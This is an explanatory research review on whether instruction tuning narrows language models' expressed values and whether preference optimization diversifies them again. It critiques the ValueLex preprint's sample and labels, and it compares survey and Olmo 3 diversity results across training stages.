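# Does instruction tuning make language model values more uniform, and does preference alignment then diversify them again?

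## The training stages and four meanings of spread in values

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it in a long stage that gives it command of language and much of its knowledge, then in several shorter stages that turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. People ask such assistants some questions that have no factual answer, for example whether a country should admit more immigrants or whether to tell a friend a hurtful truth. Researchers call the patterns in a model's answers to these questions its values.

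A 2024 study of some thirty models reported that models have no clear value orientation after pretraining, that training on instructions makes their values conform, and that training on preferences then diversifies them. The results of later experiments conflict with these findings and with each other, partly because papers use "diverse" to mean different things.

### From raw text to assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable. This is the only objective, so a hateful forum post and a declaration of human rights are treated the same way. The choice of text still matters. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*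 (2026) that automatic filters against toxic content can also remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English, so some people's writing is excluded before training begins. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, since a second question can be as natural a continuation as a reply.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo models, which makes them a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" run of 100 billion more that deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on some of the next stage's material, so comparing it before and after instruction tuning does not start from a model that has had no instruction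 training.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the base model on pairs of an instruction and a response. The model learns to imitate the responses by giving them a higher probability, so a great deal depends on who wrote them. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers. The responses came largely from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Only about 90,000 of the prompts, some 4%, came from safety collections, but other choices about the data can also affect values. For example, the team filtered out reasoning with too many Chinese characters or Chinese political values, even though the dataset was mostly mathematics, code and precise instruction following.

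The next stage is preference optimization, where each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates new responses and is trained to increase the scores the reward model gives them, often with an algorithm called PPO. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from the reference model, which is the version it started from at this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the response pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as a baseline. SimPO is a similar but simpler method that doesn't use a reference model either.

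The choice of preferred response need not depend on anybody's values. In the 200,000 pairs used for Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response always came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the bigger model reasons better. Nobody compared the responses themselves. Two responses can differ greatly in the quality of their algebra but express the same values. The value gap, meaning how much the preferred and rejected responses differ in values, is then close to zero.

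The newest common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, and a program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, runs code against tests, or checks a text against formal constraints such as a word limit. In the textbook version of van Duijn and colleagues, the verifier gives a reward of +1 or −1, while Olmo's mathematics verifier gives 1 or 0. This kind of reward favors correct answers and does not score opinions.

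Actual training runs can also include other rewards. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage for Olmo 3 Think, about 21,000 are general chat. Another language model grades the responses to these between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer and sometimes on quality alone. One source of the chat prompts includes political debates. For the Instruct variant, the technical report lists about 50,000 chat prompts among 172,000. It therefore does not support the description in *where do llm values come from*, a LessWrong post that tracks the Instruct variant's values from stage to stage, of Olmo's reinforcement learning as using only verifiable rewards. If values change in this stage, how the grading model scores responses is a possible cause, and if they don't, the reason cannot simply be that the prompts covered only mathematics and code.

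Post-training means all the training stages after pretraining. Not every model goes through all of them. For example, Ettinger and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, in a series they named RL-Zero.

### Reading values off answers

A model's value orientation is what it tends to favor when a question calls for a normative judgment, and researchers infer it from the model's answers. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" (a value, for example) to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without implying an inner state. This report uses "value" in the same sense, though researchers dispute whether the answers show even a systematic pattern. Researchers commonly elicit these answers in three ways.

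One way to measure a model's values is to use questionnaires written for people. The World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world for decades, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. A researcher can give a model the same question and options, then compare its choice with people's answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, built on this survey when they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios. They then converted the answers of the models and some 95,000 human respondents into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and self-direction.

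But people rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses open questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and scores the replies for stance, the position an answer takes on a contested topic. The model writes five answers of up to 256 tokens each. For base models, the team adds the cue "Response:" so that the model continues with an answer. GPT-4o then judges how likely each answer is to support, stay neutral on or oppose the topic. Because the topic is immigration, a "yes" to the example question counts as "oppose". Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92%.

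The score for a topic averages all five answers to each of fifty questions. A model can therefore come out half "support" and half "oppose" either by wavering on every question or by consistently answering in favor on twenty-five questions and against on the other twenty-five.

The remaining approach forces a choice between two values. In *DailyDilemmas* (2024), the model picks one of two actions in an everyday dilemma. The values attached to the chosen action count as selected, and those attached to the other count as neglected. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) leaves the form of the answer open. It presents twelve leading models with over 300,000 generated scenarios in which a response has to put one value ahead of another. A request for the complete lyrics of a new song would create such a conflict, because it is hard to fully respect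 copyright and fully satisfy the user.

The LessWrong post on Olmo uses 43,960 queries of this kind, covering 265 values. A judge model rates how much each reply favors each of the two competing values, from 0 (very opposed) to 6 (very favored), and the value with the higher rating wins the contest. A Bradley-Terry model, a type of statistical model also used to rate chess players, then computes one score per value from all the contests. Two values with equal scores have even odds of winning against each other, and a value that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time.

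Such rankings do show differences between models. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* applies the same method to the same family of data, and finds that respect for copyright ranks very high for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for xAI's Grok-4. The rankings fit some models much better than others. Grok-4's ranking correctly predicted 88.1% of contests not used to build it, while the ranking for OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 62.4%. Chance would give 50%.

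### Four kinds of spread

With answers in hand, a researcher still has to decide what to call varied.

Answer spread is how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. They vary because a model normally samples each token from a probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues ran two models five times per query on a subjective task, choosing the emoji that fits a tweet, and got inconsistent answers on more than half of the queries, even at settings meant to keep randomness low. The simple measure of answer spread is Shannon entropy, which is the sum of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. It is 0 bits if the answer never changes and about 1.58 bits if three answers are equally likely.

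Entropy depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely option, so entropy comparisons between training stages are meaningful only at the same settings. Suppose a model picks among three one-token answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1, which gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. At temperature 0.2, the same model gives the leading answer about 68% of the time, and the entropy drops to 1.23 bits without any training. If the software always picks the most likely token, entropy is zero for every model.

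Profile contrast is how unequally one model weights different values, such as competence and kindness, measured as the standard deviation of its value scores. Four values with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0, and four with scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2. Profile contrast is separate from answer spread. A model that gives the same reply every time it sees a given dilemma has no answer spread, but its profile is flat if it chooses kindness in half of the dilemmas and competence in the other half. Profile contrast also doesn't capture reordering. If the scores change from 5, 5, 1 and 1 to 1, 1, 5 and 5, the model's priorities have reversed, but the standard deviation is still 2.

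Between-model spread is how far apart the values of different models are, measured here as the average distance over all pairs of models. For multiple-choice answers, a suitable measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities for each option. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues treat each model as a cloud of points and use a distance that also separates a shift of the cloud's center from a change in its shape and size. When they compared models with national populations, the shift of the center accounted for about 92% of the squared distance.

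Viewpoint range is the number of distinct positions one answer presents. A reply on immigration that makes the case for open borders, closed borders and quotas has a range of three, while a reply that argues only for quotas has a range of one. A model that gives the three-sided reply every time would score "neutral" on every run and have an answer spread of zero, so it would be completely uniform by answer spread but highly pluralistic by viewpoint range.

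### Two models and one question

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two models answer a question with three options, A, B and C, before and after a round of training.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits |
| Model 2, before | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits |
| Model 1, after | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |
| Model 2, after | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |

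Before training, both models spread their probability almost evenly across the options. They differ by 0.10 on A, 0.10 on B and nothing on C, so the total variation distance between them is (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. After training, each model puts most of its probability on one option, and entropy has fallen by a full bit in both. But the models favor different options, so the distance is now (0.85 + 0.85)/2 = 0.85. The same training has made each model's answers more uniform while increasing the difference between the models.

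If both models had settled on A, their entropies would have fallen by exactly the same amount, but the distance between them would have gone to zero, so measuring entropy alone would not distinguish the two outcomes.

A study that reports only the entropy of the two models' pooled answers would record a loss of diversity and miss that the models had moved apart. The pooled probabilities go from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, and their entropy falls from 1.58 to 1.24 bits, mainly because the models now rarely choose option C. This pooled entropy is the sum of the average entropy within the models, which falls from 1.57 to 0.57 bits, and a term for the disagreement between them, which rises from 0.01 to 0.67 bits.

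So the question whether instruction tuning makes values more uniform, and whether preference optimization then diversifies them, is really four questions:

- Does a model give less varied answers to a repeated question after instruction tuning, and more varied ones after preference optimization?
- Do a model's scores for different values draw together after instruction tuning and pull apart after preference optimization?
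- Do different models move closer to one another in the values they favor, and then further away?
- Does a single answer present fewer positions, and then more?

A study of one kind of spread does not answer questions about the others. Even if every model on the market had lower entropy, any answer to the last three questions would still be possible.

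## The 2024 study that made the claim, and what its data show

The claim that instruction tuning makes values conform and later training diversifies them comes from *Beyond Human Norms*, an April 2024 preprint that Biedma, Yi and colleagues marked as work in progress. They used a method they named ValueLex to investigate whether language models have values of their own that scales designed for people would miss. They compared models on several factors, including training stage, model size and training data, and covered training stage in only a few sentences.

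### From 43,884 words to three values

ValueLex builds on the lexical hypothesis from personality psychology, which holds that the traits people care about end up as words in their language. Psychologists using this approach take value words from dictionaries, have people rate themselves on those words, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. Biedma and colleagues instead asked the models for the words. They wrote fifteen prompts, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system." Others asked which virtues the model holds in the highest regard, or which words would sum up its guiding principles.

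Thirty-two models are few for this kind of statistics. To get more respondents, the team ran the models at different sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p (which excludes the least likely tokens), and counted each variant as a separate respondent. This produced 525 respondents and 43,884 words, which the team reduced to 197 distinct terms. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, and clustering by meaning to sort the terms into three values with two parts each:

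- Competence consists of self-competence, meaning the model's own abilities, and user orientation, meaning its usefulness to the person asking. Typical words are "accuracy" and "efficiency".
- Character has a social part, with words like "friendliness", and an idealistic part, with words like "altruism" and "freedom".
- Integrity has a professional part, with words like "confidentiality", and an ethical part, with words like "justice".

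It isn't entirely clear which models produced the 197 terms. Biedma and colleagues attribute them to all models in a figure, but in the appendix they attribute them to aligned models, their name for models that have had more than instruction tuning. The appendix is probably closer to the truth. The base models alone produced 564 distinct terms under the same procedure, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 197 for all models. The 525 respondents also divide into exactly 21 for each of the 25 models in the sample that had some post-training.

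Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize most of these steps in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They propose a rival set of values, so they have an interest in finding faults, but some of their objections are serious. They argue that changing the sampling settings doesn't steer a model toward different values. If so, the 525 respondents are more like 25 respondents who each filled in the form 21 times. In their own study, they gave each of 33 models 21 different instructions, such as to answer as an assistant that wants an exciting life.

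They also object to asking models directly about their values, because people describe themselves in flattering terms and models may do the same. When they searched the ValueLex terms for Schwartz's ten basic values, they found no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism. Models expressed all three when asked about concrete choices, such as whether to take a demanding course.

Another of their objections is weaker. ValueLex treats two values as related if models tend to name them in the same answer, and Ye and colleagues show that the resulting relations mostly contradict Schwartz's theory of human values. Biedma and colleagues would expect this mismatch, because they argue that models' values have a different structure from people's.

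### Scoring fifty unfinished sentences

The team used a sentence completion test to measure how strongly each model favors these values. They adapted the forty sentence openings of a test by the psychologist Julian Rotter into a set of fifty, including "I secretly..." and "Other LLMs...". GPT-4 then scored the completions for each value from 0 to 6, with 3 as neutral. Its scores agreed with human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and small disagreements lower the result less than large ones. GPT-4 therefore seems to rate the completions much as people do, but that doesn't show whether the completions reveal values.

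Base models scored neutral. Instruction-tuned models scored slightly above neutral on all six parts of the three values, and aligned models scored higher still. Biedma and colleagues also report a strong preference for Competence across all models, which is hard to reconcile with neutral scores for base models. Larger models showed a stronger preference for Competence and a slightly weaker one for the other values, and GPT-4 put less weight on Character than on the other two.

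The claim is most convincing if it is about how unequally a single model weights different values. A base model that scores 3 on everything has no priorities, so two such models can't differ in their priorities. Instruction tuning raises all six scores a little, and recognizable profiles, such as GPT-4's low weight on Character, appear only in the aligned models. If that is right, any distinct set of priorities must come from training after the base model.

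But a model can average 3 either because its completions express no value or because they often favor a value, such as kindness, and just as often reject it. In one example from the preprint, the base version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, continued "I..." by writing about owning 16GB of Corsair memory and wondering whether to upgrade. This expresses no value, so 3 is the only sensible score. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, completed the same sentence with a liking for books and learning, which GPT-4 can score. The flat profile of base models may therefore show only that they often write about something other than values when given a single word to continue.

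The choice of values to score causes a similar problem. Biedma and colleagues derived Competence, Character and Integrity from the words of post-trained models, then scored base models on the same three values. The base models' own words gave a different structure, close to Schwartz's, which sets change against conservation and concern for others against self-enhancement. A scale for accuracy and usefulness can hardly measure whether a model favors religion over leisure. Biedma and colleagues also scored some models on Schwartz's ten values, but they present results only for GPT-4, Mistral Large and the largest Llama 2 chat model, which are all aligned.

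### High conformity is not uniformity

Biedma and colleagues write in their introduction that alignment "diversifies values further", and in their results section that it "further improves conformity". The two statements don't contradict each other, because they use "conformity" to mean scoring high on a value. A model that scores 6 on Integrity conforms fully to Integrity, whatever other models score. Their finding that instruction tuning increases conformity is therefore about how high the scores are, and we can't tell from it whether any of the four kinds of spread went up or down.

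An invented example shows how the two sentences could both be true. Suppose a base model scores 3 on all six parts and instruction tuning raises every score to 3.5. After alignment, the scores are 5, 5, 4.5, 4.5, 4 and 4. Conformity, the average score, rises from 3 to 3.5 and then to 4.5. Profile contrast is 0 for the first two models and 0.41 for the aligned one, so in this sense alignment has diversified the model's values. But if the aligned model had scored 4.5 on every part, conformity would have risen by the same amount and contrast would still be 0.

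Very high scores limit how much spread is possible. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores that average 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 3, because half of them could be 0 and the other half 6. Scores that average 5.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.08. A training stage that pushed the scores for every value toward the top of the scale would eventually flatten the profiles.

To decide between these possibilities, we would need the standard deviation of each model's scores or the distances between models. Biedma and colleagues discuss neither in their results. The closest they come to discussing the spread between models is a remark that variants of Llama differ a lot in Integrity and Competence, but they attribute those differences to the data behind each variant, not to alignment.

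### 564 distinct terms against 197

The word lists show a different pattern from the sentence completions. The 183 base-model respondents supplied 11,652 words, including 564 distinct terms, while the 525 post-trained respondents supplied 43,884 words but only 197 distinct terms. That is about 48 distinct terms per thousand words for the base models and about 4.5 for the post-trained models. A larger sample would normally contain more distinct words, so sample size can't explain the difference.

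The lists also differ in content, with religion, family, money, marriage and leisure in those from base models, and accuracy, inclusivity, professionalism and user-friendliness in those from post-trained models. Biedma and colleagues take this to mean that base models hold more of the human values found in their training text. But they also conclude from the sentence completions that the same models have no particular orientation, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Whether such varied words are values or just noise is a separate dispute.

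Like pooled entropy, a count of distinct terms in a pool of answers combines answer spread with between-model spread. The varied sampling settings also add variety. The count does not measure profile contrast, since a model can name a hundred values and weight them all equally.

This comparison also can't show what preference optimization did, because the 197 terms come from instruction-tuned and aligned models together. According to the team's labels, 23 of those 25 models are aligned. If alignment had restored the variety of the base models, this group should have come closer to 564 terms. At face value, the count shows a narrowing between the base models and the finished ones, with no sign of a later recovery.

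The size of the narrowing is uncertain, because the number of distinct terms depends on how the team merged similar words. Ye and colleagues later counted 745 unique values in the ValueLex data, which they describe as coming from fine-tuned models. If so, fine-tuned models produced more distinct values than base models, which produced 564. But that description may be wrong, because the two original lists total 761 terms, and the 745 could be both lists combined with 16 duplicates removed.

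### Two sibling models against twenty-three mostly unrelated ones

Biedma and colleagues label seven of the 32 models in their sample as pretrained, two as instruction-tuned and 23 as aligned. The two instruction-tuned models are the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), both are Llama 2 models that the institute trained on the same 326,154 instruction examples. They therefore differ mainly in size.

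The aligned group is much more mixed, including models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, Zhipu, Baichuan, Upstage and the research group LMSYS. Its 23 models form 253 pairs, 225 of which combine models from different developers. The instruction-tuned group has only one pair, and both models come from the same developer.

This difference alone can make alignment appear to diversify values. Suppose a model's score on some value is the sum of a level that depends only on the training stage, a part that depends on the developer's choices, and a small part that depends on the model's size. When we compare two models at the same stage, the stage's contribution cancels out. Say the developer and size parts are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.1. The average squared difference is then 0.2 for two models from the same developer (2 × 0.1) and 2.2 for two models from different developers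 (2 × 1.1). The second is eleven times the first, even though neither instruction tuning nor alignment affects spread in this example.

A larger group also tends to look more diverse if we judge diversity by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Two random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 are on average 1.13 apart, while the highest and lowest of 23 draws are on average about 3.9 apart. Using the average distance between pairs would remove this problem, but the two instruction-tuned models would still be closely related.

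Ivison and colleagues also published results that show how much the choice of models matters in practice. They used ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text. This is only one behavior and not a profile of values, but they measured it for several relevant models. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three different sets of instruction data:

| Instruction data | Toxic responses |
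|---|---|
| Tulu 2 mixture | 7.0% |
| ShareGPT conversations only | 12.6% |
| Older Tulu mixture | 39.9% |

None of these three models had preference optimization, but their rates span 33 percentage points. The two Tulu 2 models in the ValueLex sample, which share the same instruction data, have rates of 7.0% and 1.7%. An instruction-tuned group with more varied training data could have looked diverse too.

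The same paper includes two models that differ greatly in toxicity after almost identical preference training. Ivison and colleagues trained the DPO version of Tulu 2 with the method and preference dataset used for another model, Zephyr-Beta. The 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with DPO produced toxic text 0.5% of the time, and Zephyr-Beta did so 64.0% of the time. This difference probably comes from earlier choices, since Zephyr-Beta was built on a different base model, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and different instruction data. Someone who saw only the two finished models might attribute the difference to preference optimization.

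### Aligned models without preference optimization

The aligned group also contains models, such as Vicuna, that never had preference optimization, so even a fair comparison between the groups wouldn't isolate its effect. LMSYS describes Vicuna version 1.5 in its model card, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, as Llama 2 with supervised instruction fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. LMSYS mentions no other stage of training.

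Another is Orca 2, a set of small models that Microsoft trained on answers from larger ones. The aim was to teach them to choose a way of reasoning that suits each task, rather than simply imitate the larger models. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) write that their models had no RLHF training for safety, and suggest it as a possible improvement. They too class Vicuna as an instruction-tuned model. But Orca 2 learned about values during instruction tuning. For about 602,000 of their queries, Mitra and colleagues replaced the system instruction with a general one stating that the model is helpful and harmless and follows ethical guidelines. If Orca 2 scores high on Integrity, this training could be why.

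Phi-1 is an odder choice because it is a model for writing code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Textbooks Are All You Need* how they pretrained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on text of "textbook quality" and then fine-tuned it on coding exercises. They mention no preference stage in their summary of the training. It is hard to interpret such a model's completions of "Love means..." or "My greatest fear...".

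The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in the ValueLex sample may be another such case. Ivison and colleagues list Mistral-Instruct among models without a reinforcement learning component. But Biedma and colleagues call the model they tested "Mistral-tiny" and don't give a version, so it could be a later model with different training.

The labels are especially confusing for the models derived from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The sample has four of these, and only one of them had preference optimization:

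| Model | Training after Llama 2 | Preference optimization | Label in ValueLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 326,154 instruction examples | No | Instruction-tuned |
| Vicuna 1.5 | About 125,000 ShareGPT conversations | No | Aligned |
| Orca 2 | Demonstrations of reasoning by larger models | No | Aligned |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's own training, including reinforcement learning | Yes | Aligned |

More than a third of Tulu 2's training examples, about 114,000, come from a reconstruction of the ShareGPT data used to train Vicuna. The ValueLex comparison counts any difference between the two models' values as a difference between instruction tuning and alignment, although neither model went through preference optimization.

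If Vicuna, Orca 2 and Phi-1 were classified correctly, the sample would have five instruction-tuned models from three developers and at most 20 aligned ones. The groups would still be far from comparable, but the instruction-tuned group would no longer consist of just two closely related models. Biedma and colleagues don't report whether their findings would hold after this change.

### A comparison that was possible at the time

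Biedma and colleagues didn't follow any model from one training stage to the next. They could have made a partial comparison, since their sample includes base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan at two sizes each. Comparing each base model with its chat version would have removed the differences between developers. But it would not have separated the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference optimization, because a chat model such as Llama 2 Chat has been through both.

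Biedma and colleagues could have used Tulu 2 to compare the same models before and after each stage of training. Ivison and colleagues released two versions of it in November 2023, five months before the ValueLex preprint. The models named Tulu 2 had only instruction tuning, while those named Tulu 2+DPO had instruction tuning followed by preference optimization. Together with the Llama 2 base models, they form a complete sequence at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Biedma and colleagues already had the base and instruction-tuned models in their sample, so they would have needed to add only the two DPO models.

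On toxicity, for example, DPO reduced the rate from 7.0% to 0.5% in the smaller model and from 1.7% to 1.1% in the larger one, so the gap between them shrank from 5.3 percentage points to 0.6. Preference optimization made the two models more alike on this one behavior, but their rates had little room to differ once both were near zero.

Ye and colleagues included both versions of Tulu 2, at both sizes, among their 33 models, but they looked for correlations between values across all models and don't report how the versions differ. The comparison is even easier with newer models. The Allen Institute released the instruction-tuned, DPO and final versions of *Tulu 3* (2024) separately, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

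### The claim disappears from later work

Three of the five ValueLex researchers, Xiaoyuan Yi, Maosong Sun and Xing Xie, worked on a larger project a year later. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents an online platform that scores 33 leading models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The platform uses four value systems: ValueLex's Competence, Character and Integrity; Schwartz's ten values; the five foundations of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity); and a list of safety risks.

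Yao and colleagues neither repeat nor test the claim about training stages, and they don't group models by how developers trained them. They give no reason for leaving the claim out, so the omission isn't a retraction. They still use "conformity" to mean how well a model's behavior matches a given value.

They have changed how they measure values, and this has consequences for the original claim. Yao and colleagues argue that fixed sets of questions can make different models look alike. When they put such a set to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all four got nearly the same scores. They therefore use another language model to generate new questions, searching for ones that get responses that express values and make the tested models' value priorities diverge as much as possible. With these questions, the same four models showed clear differences.

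How diverse a group of models looks depends on the questions as well as the models. ValueLex used a fixed set of fifty sentence openings, which may have hidden some differences. The method that generates questions selects them for producing disagreement, so they will tend to overstate how much models differ in ordinary use. Yao and colleagues also generate new questions when developers release or update a model. This helps distinguish current models, but a change in spread between two training stages would mean little if the models at each stage had answered different questions.

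## The case that post-training narrows the range of answers

Biedma and colleagues took the neutral scores of base models as a sign that these models have no value orientation. Other researchers think base models give varied answers because they reproduce some of the disagreement in their training text, and that post-training removes this disagreement. The evidence for this view is mostly about how much answers vary.

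Pretraining pushes a model toward the split of answers in its training text. Suppose that 60% of the texts that take a side on some question answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.42 bits, because its loss is high on each text that answers "no". The split in the text need not match the one among people, since some people write far more than others. The later stages instead train the model toward responses that somebody wrote or preferred, and these may come from only one side.

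### Early results from opinion surveys

The first results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls on topics such as guns, privacy and health. They could read the probability a model gave to each option directly, so they didn't need to ask each question many times. They left out refusals and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1.

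Their score measures how close a model's distribution of answers is to that of a group of people. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the answer scale it moves. Dividing this by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 1 for a perfect match and 0 for opposite ends of the scale. These are the scores for OpenAI's models and three of the political groups:

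| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

Every tuned model is further from very liberal, moderate and very conservative Americans than its base model is. The most extreme case is text-davinci-003, which tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%. Its distance from very conservative Americans also grew about twice as much as its distance from very liberal ones. But tuning didn't always have a large effect. AI21's j1-grande scored 0.810 for moderates and its tuned successor scored 0.804, although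 Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning too.

These scores support the view less well than they seem to, because a model can score highly by giving every option the same probability. Suppose people's answers on a four-point scale split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.90, while a model that always picks the second option scores 0.77. The small base model ada may be an example of this. Of the nine models, it was the closest to both very conservative and very liberal Americans, as we would expect from a model that spreads its probability evenly rather than reflecting any group's opinions.

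The tuned group also mixes models trained on human feedback by supervised learning with others trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison can therefore show that post-training changed the answers, but not which stage changed them.

A year later, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced the term "distributional pluralism" to describe a model that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They report initial experiments in which standard alignment techniques made models less pluralistic in this sense, and cite other work that suggests the same. They argue that methods such as RLHF are based on the assumption that a model should fit the average human preference, which treats disagreement between people as noise.

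Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer about as often as a population does, which is stricter than matching how varied the population's answers are. If 60% of a population answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "yes" 40% of the time has the right entropy but the wrong majority. Sorensen and colleagues don't claim that a model should always match a population. Such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it isn't clear which population a general assistant should match.

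Researchers also found narrowing in longer texts. *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, a 2024 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues, found that RLHF reduces both answer spread, which is variety among outputs for the same prompt, and variety across different prompts, which falls if a model starts to write about every subject in the same way. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite this result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* as evidence about summarization, where a narrower range of outputs needn't involve any opinion.

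### A divided population or an undecided one

Varied answers can come from indecision as well as disagreement. Suppose five of ten people firmly answer "yes" to a question and the other five firmly answer "no". Ten undecided people who each toss a coin would probably give similar totals, but only the first group is divided. A model that answers "yes" half of the time could resemble either group.

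Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this distinction to measure how varied a model's concepts are. In two domains with rich data on human behavior, they had language models simulate populations of individuals, then compared the variation in each individual's answers with the variation across the whole population. No model was as diverse as people, and aligned models were generally less diverse than their instruction-tuned counterparts.

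The models on both sides of this comparison had instruction tuning, which suggests that later training caused the difference. If the same is true of values, it counts against the claim that preference alignment diversifies them. But Murthy and colleagues studied concepts, and two people can share a concept of fairness while disagreeing about what is fair. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the models were more diverse before instruction tuning.

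### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They measured the spread of answers from thirteen 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. One is the base model. Three are from the Think line, which reasons before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Each line has one model after instruction tuning (SFT), one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

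Each model wrote sixteen answers to every prompt in fifteen tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The team removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only final answers. All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so differences in sampling can't explain the results. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, and moving it from its recommended settings to the shared ones reduced its diversity by 11% on the main measure, a small drop compared with the changes caused by training.

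The team used four measures:

- Lexical diversity counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the answers, relative to the number that random text of the same length would contain.
- Semantic diversity, the main measure, uses a separate model called SBERT to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. It is 0 if all answers have the same meaning and close to 1 if they are unrelated.
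- The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. If sixteen answers form two unrelated groups of eight, and the answers within each group are identical, the score is 2. If the groups have fifteen answers and one, it is 1.26.
- Logical diversity relies on a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is 0 if all answers imply each other and 1 if they are neutral toward each other. It rises above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

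The next table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored. It gives the average over all fifteen tasks and the result for PRISM, a dataset the team used to test whether models give a single perspective on contested topics.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
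| Instruct, average | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average | none | none | −7 | 93% |
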